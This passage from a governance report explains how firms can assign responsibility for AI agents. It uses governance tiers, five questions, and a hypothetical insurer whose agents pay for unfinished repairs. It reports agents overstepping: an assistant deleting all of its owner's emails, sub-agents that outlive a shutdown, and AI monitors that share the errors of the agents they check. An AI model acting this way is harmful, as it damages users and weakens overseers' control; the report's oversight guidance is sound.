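Supporters of borrowing reply that some safeguards don't need much of a safety culture to work. A program that reserves the wages takes little work to write, and it blocks an excessive payment even if nobody at the company cares about safety. Error budgets also spread through software companies without a nuclear-style regulator. Even aviation's reporting system began modestly. Rowan Powel, who manages safety data at the EU's aviation regulator, describes it as a 1960s idea that started with paper forms and faxes. It took a lot of staff time but was "enormously effective", Powel says in *AI and Data 4 Safety*.

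The reply is convincing for reservations, checked handovers and automatic limits, as long as nobody turns them off. The wholesaler's administrator turned off a check to clear a backlog, and managers can prevent that only if they are willing to accept the backlog. The reply is weaker for incident reporting, because no program can make staff believe a promise that they won't suffer for speaking up.

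### One firm's agents and strangers' agents

The wholesaler's directors can order most of these arrangements inside the company. They can train and test supervisors, approve each new version of an agent, list the services it may use and bring in an outside investigator after a serious failure. If finance and IT disagree, somebody above both can decide.

When the wholesaler's purchasing agent deals with a freight company's agent, neither company can make the other install a limit or open its logs. Aircraft with different owners share the sky safely because governments have agreed on common standards and controllers direct the traffic. Agents that meet online have no controller. A national regulator's power mostly ends at the border, and Pustozerova and colleagues call the treatment of agents that operate across several legal systems an open question.

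The companies that host AI models and agents could fill part of the gap, since they can cut off a customer whose agent misbehaves. Ansari judged ten of the twenty measures to be central tools for such platforms, compared with seven for a national regulator, five for countries acting together and one for an industry regulating itself. These are one researcher's judgements, but the reasoning is plausible. Ansari also thinks anti-money-laundering rules are a better model than arms control, because banks already check huge numbers of small transactions between strangers. Those rules took thirty years to build and depend on cooperation among more than 200 jurisdictions.

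Platforms can't control an agent that doesn't use them. Anyone can download an openly available model and run it on their own computer. If the freight company does this, the wholesaler can control only what its own agent sends, accepts and pays.

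## Which arrangement suits which deployment

Before a company decides who should answer for an agent, it has to work out how far its authority extends. In a framework written for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute sort systems of agents into three tiers on this basis and identify who can act in each.

### The three tiers

In the first tier, *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent. It can set permissions, keep the logs and shut everything down without asking anybody. The wholesaler's treasury, purchasing and payroll agents belong in this tier.

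In the second, *federated governance*, several organisations run agents under shared rules. They may have negotiated the rules among themselves or accepted them from an operator, such as an online marketplace. Each organisation can stop only its own agents, but the rules can define words such as "delivery", give everyone time to cancel a deal and require everyone to help after an incident. An operator can also suspend an agent that breaks the rules.

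In the third tier, *open environments*, no single authority governs all the agents, so no one can make a stranger's agent shut down or reveal its principal. Security researchers who examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. A company can limit its own agent to a few fairly harmless actions, or adopt voluntary identity standards and deal with others that do the same. Some failures in this tier have no fix at present.

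The least governed link decides a system's tier, so a company can change tier by accident. Suppose the wholesaler built its purchasing agent to email human salespeople, and a supplier then puts an agent in charge of its inbox. The system has left the first tier, though nobody at the wholesaler changed anything. (Detailed replies within seconds at three in the morning are a hint.)

Using an outside company's model doesn't have this effect, because Reid and colleagues treat a company and its AI vendor as jointly deploying one agent. This works as a way to classify systems, but it could mislead someone choosing an owner. The wholesaler can switch off the vendor's agent but may be unable to find out why it confused two names.

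Reid and colleagues ask for both a named owner and accountability attached to roles, to address different failures. A named owner helps when an investigator knows which agent was at fault but can't connect it to a person. If the investigator can't identify the agent, accountability attached to roles still requires whoever approved the system or looked after a safeguard to explain what happened.

### Five questions

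The tier shows who can act, but a company still has to divide the work among its own staff. Five questions can help. The selection is this report's own, though some published schemes include similar questions.

1. Does one organisation control every part? If not, a named owner can answer only for their own side, and each organisation needs a contact whom the others can reach.
2. Can one person inspect and stop the agent? An owner who can stop it but can't inspect it needs an engineer with a defined duty to do so.
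3. Does it live long enough to be assigned? If not, the company should assign the design, or the agent that starts the others.
4. Can its actions be undone? If not, someone should approve them first, or the system should delay them.
5. Is the review load within one person's capacity? If not, the company needs more reviewers, fewer reviews or a slower agent.

If every answer is yes, one named owner with a deputy is enough. If the answer to the second or fifth question is no, the company needs several roles internally. If the answer to the first is no, each company involved needs roles of its own. The answer to the third mostly affects what goes in the register. If the answer to the fourth is no, the company needs to add a safeguard whichever arrangement it chooses.

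Dayos, the software company in IMDA's case study, decided how much freedom to give its IT support agent by scoring each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent resolves 60% of requests alone, proposes a fix that an engineer must approve for another 30%, and doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The five questions leave out severity because it has more to do with how many safeguards an agent needs than with who should be in charge of them. But Dayos's last category shows that a company can also decide not to use an agent.

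The fourth question is easy to get wrong, because undoing an action may need somebody else's consent. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers. While the agent is negotiating, someone corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. A manager could cancel the order if it were inside one company, but here the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

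### Four kinds of deployment

The table gives typical answers, and a particular agent may differ.

| | Personal assistant | A department's single agent | Orchestrator with many sub-agents | Agents of different firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation controls every part? | Yes, until it contacts outsiders | Usually | Yes, if all the sub-agents are in-house | No |
| One person can inspect and stop it? | Usually | Yes, with the right access and training | One person can stop it, but can't follow all its work | Only on their own side |
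| Lives long enough to be assigned? | Yes | Yes | The orchestrator does, but the sub-agents don't | Often, but the other firm can replace its agent at any time |
| Actions can be undone? | Calendar entries can, but sent emails can't | Often, if it changes only internal records | Less often, because a mistake can spread first | Rarely without the other firm's consent |
| One person can review the work? | Yes | Usually | No | Only if deals are few |
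| Suitable arrangement | The user as named owner, within limits the employer sets | A named owner and a deputy | A named owner for the orchestrator, plus defined roles | Defined roles at each firm, a contract and a named contact on each side |

A personal assistant is the easiest agent to assign to an owner, but the owner's expertise doesn't guarantee control. Reid and colleagues mention an alignment director at Meta who watched her own assistant delete all her emails. It ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. IMDA advises against installing OpenClaw on a main work device that holds sensitive data, or leaving it unsupervised for long periods. An employee who approves her own assistant may overlook such precautions, so the employer should set the limits.

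An orchestrator is an agent that starts sub-agents and gives them tasks. Its owner can answer for the sub-agents only if stopping the orchestrator also stops them. Reid and colleagues recommend building in this shutdown, along with a time limit after which each sub-agent shuts itself down and a cap on how many can run at once. A company should test the stop while many sub-agents are running, since a test with only one may miss those that keep running after the orchestrator stops.

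Business between the agents of different firms is still at an early stage. Pactum's software already negotiates for Walmart with its suppliers, within set limits, but humans still represent the suppliers.

### An insurer pays for repairs that nobody has made

The following case is hypothetical, though insurers already use similar systems. Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes Project Nemo, which handles Australian claims of up to AUD 500 for food that spoiled in power cuts. Seven agents plan the work, check the policy and the weather, look for fraud and calculate the payment, but a human decides whether to pay. Allianz has automated more of its German pet insurance, where 49.7% of claims were processed fully automatically in 2025, according to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*.

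The hypothetical insurer is British and covers homes. Its claims system runs on an outside developer's model and starts up to 40 sub-agents at a time, one for each claim. It exchanges messages with a repair firm's agent and can pay bills of up to £5,000 without human approval. The repair firm charges a fixed £4,800 to dry out and replaster a room after a burst pipe.

One week in January, the repair firm updates its agent, which starts marking jobs "complete" after the first inspection. The insurer's system treats this as meaning that the repair is finished. Reid and colleagues warn that two firms' agents can use the same field name with different meanings, even when they share a message format. That same week, the model's developer releases a new version. The old version usually requested photographs of the finished work before paying, but the new one accepts the word "complete".

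On Friday evening the system pays £4,800 on each of 60 claims for repairs that nobody has started, £288,000 in all. It also closes the claims, so some customers lose the temporary accommodation that the insurer was paying for. At eight on Saturday morning, monitoring software detects the missing photographs and sends an alert. Another 25 such claims, worth £120,000, are due for payment at six that evening.

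The answer to most of the five questions is no. The insurer controls neither the model nor the repair firm's agent. The head of claims can stop payments but can't inspect the model. The sub-agents last a few minutes each. The insurer can't take the money back without the repair firm's consent or a court order. In a cold week the system settles 300 claims a day, and checking them all at four minutes each would take 20 hours.

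| Duty | Single owner | Defined roles | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to alerts | Head of claims | Duty claims manager | Duty claims manager |
| Stop payments | Head of claims | Duty claims manager | Duty claims manager or head of claims |
| Approve new versions of the model | Head of claims | Engineering lead | Engineering lead |
| Agree with the repair firm what its messages mean | Head of claims | Supplier manager | Supplier manager |
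| Explain the mistake to customers | Head of claims | Complaints manager | Head of claims |
| Approve compensation | Head of claims | Complaints manager | Complaints manager, up to a limit |
| Decide when to restart payments | Head of claims | Engineering lead | Head of claims, after the engineering lead and supplier manager have both signed |

#### Under a single owner

The alert goes to the head of claims. If she sees it, she stops payments within minutes, and nobody questions her authority. On Monday she reopens the claims, sends all 60 customers the same explanation, and approves compensation for those who had to find somewhere else to stay.

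Fixing the fault goes less well, because neither the insurer's engineers nor the repair firm reports to her. The repair firm soon admits that its agent used the wrong word and corrects it. Payments look normal again, so she restarts them without learning that the new model no longer asks for photographs. The next supplier to send a wrong status will cause the same problem.

The arrangement fails much sooner if she is hiking without phone signal that Saturday. Nobody else is allowed to stop the payments, so the 25 claims go through at six and the total rises to £408,000. A deputy would solve this, and appointing one is a first step towards defined roles.

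#### Under defined roles

The duty claims manager is at work when the alert arrives and stops payments by 8:15. The engineering lead compares the two versions of the model and restores the old one by noon. On Monday the supplier manager asks the repair firm about its messages. Both faults are found sooner than they would be under a single owner.

The customers fare worse because they receive conflicting explanations. The complaints manager, relying on what the engineers have found, writes that a software update caused the mistake, while the repair firm tells them that the insurer misread its message. Each account is partly true, and a family with a wet ceiling now has to argue with both companies. The complaints manager approves the customers' accommodation costs, but nobody is responsible for reconciling the explanations.

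The engineering lead also restarts payments on Saturday afternoon, because the engineers have finished their part of the work. The old model usually but not always requested photographs, so a few of the 25 claims might still go through. The insurer could prevent this by giving one person the decision to restart, as the combination does.

#### Under a combination

The duty claims manager stops payments at a quarter past eight and phones the head of claims. If she doesn't answer, they stay stopped. Once she tells the duty manager that she is taking over, she directs the response. She hears from the engineers and the supplier manager before she writes to customers, so her letter can mention both causes. The complaints manager pays for customers' accommodation without waiting for her to approve each case.

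Payments restart only after the engineering lead and the supplier manager have run the 60 claims through the corrected system and signed the result, which takes until Tuesday. Meanwhile, customers and repair firms with valid claims have to wait for their money, and some will complain.

The combination can fail by turning into one of the other arrangements. If colleagues ask the head of claims to approve every small change, she becomes as overloaded as a single owner. They may also check their own work less carefully because they expect her to find any mistakes. If she rarely gets involved, the managers will start making her decisions, each for their own part.

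Distributed responsibility with one named owner suits this insurer best, because the system needs several kinds of knowledge and customers need one person who can speak for the company. A small broker with one agent that drafts letters would gain little from dividing responsibility among five posts.

#### Getting the money back

Under all three arrangements, the insurer still owes its customers the repairs their policies cover. The cheapest solution is to agree with the repair firm that the £288,000 counts as advance payment. If the firm goes bankrupt before doing the 60 jobs, the insurer may have to pay another firm to do them, however well it has divided the duties.

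A waiting period and a cap on total payments could have made a bigger difference than the choice of arrangement. Reid and colleagues recommend a waiting period before transactions between firms become final. If the insurer had held Friday's payments for 24 hours, whoever answered the alert could have cancelled all 60. A cap on the total could also have helped, because a limit of £5,000 per payment doesn't stop 60 payments of £4,800. At Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in another of IMDA's case studies, the personnel director caps the total payroll transfer before an agent runs it each month. If the insurer had capped payments to the repair firm at £150,000 an evening, and no others were due, 31 would have gone out and 29 would have waited.

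#### What British regulators expect

A British insurer couldn't rely on defined roles alone, because its senior managers answer to the regulators for their areas. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two main financial regulators, reminded firms in November that obligations stay with the business and its senior managers when it uses agents. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) also covers what the regulator expects of technology providers.

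How this works for a system like the insurer's is less clear. In July the FCA published the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail financial services. Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) notes that no respondent wanted to change how senior managers are held accountable. But the review called on the FCA to clarify how the rules apply when decisions are spread across several systems. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI and the future of retail financial* (2026), more autonomous systems may make it harder to identify who is responsible and to keep meaningful human control. Until the FCA does so, the head of claims, or the senior manager above her, can't be sure what counts as reasonable steps for 40 sub-agents.

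### Early signs of failure

An owner who has never refused anything may be approving requests without reading them. If one request in twenty deserves a refusal, the chance that 100 in a row all deserve approval is about 0.6%. The owner could have an innocent explanation, such as persuading colleagues to drop bad requests before submitting them. A company can find out by asking the owner to explain a few recent approvals. An AI system that checks other agents deserves the same suspicion if it never objects, because it may share their mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a test of more than 350 language models in which, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

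A company can find duties with two holders or none by asking people separately what they would do in a particular situation. The insurer could ask its managers who would stop payments on a Saturday and who would tell the repair firm. If two people name themselves, each may leave the job to the other. If everyone names someone who left in the autumn, nobody holds the duty, whatever the organisation chart shows. The insurer should repeat the exercise after any reorganisation.

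An escalation contact who doesn't answer is the easiest problem to find, because a test call will reveal it. Test calls should come without warning and outside office hours. If each of two contacts answers four calls out of five, and their absences are unrelated, a caller will reach at least one of them 96% of the time. But absences often coincide, especially at Christmas, so the company also has to decide what the agent does when nobody answers. For an agent that pays bills, the safest rule is usually to hold the payments until someone answers.
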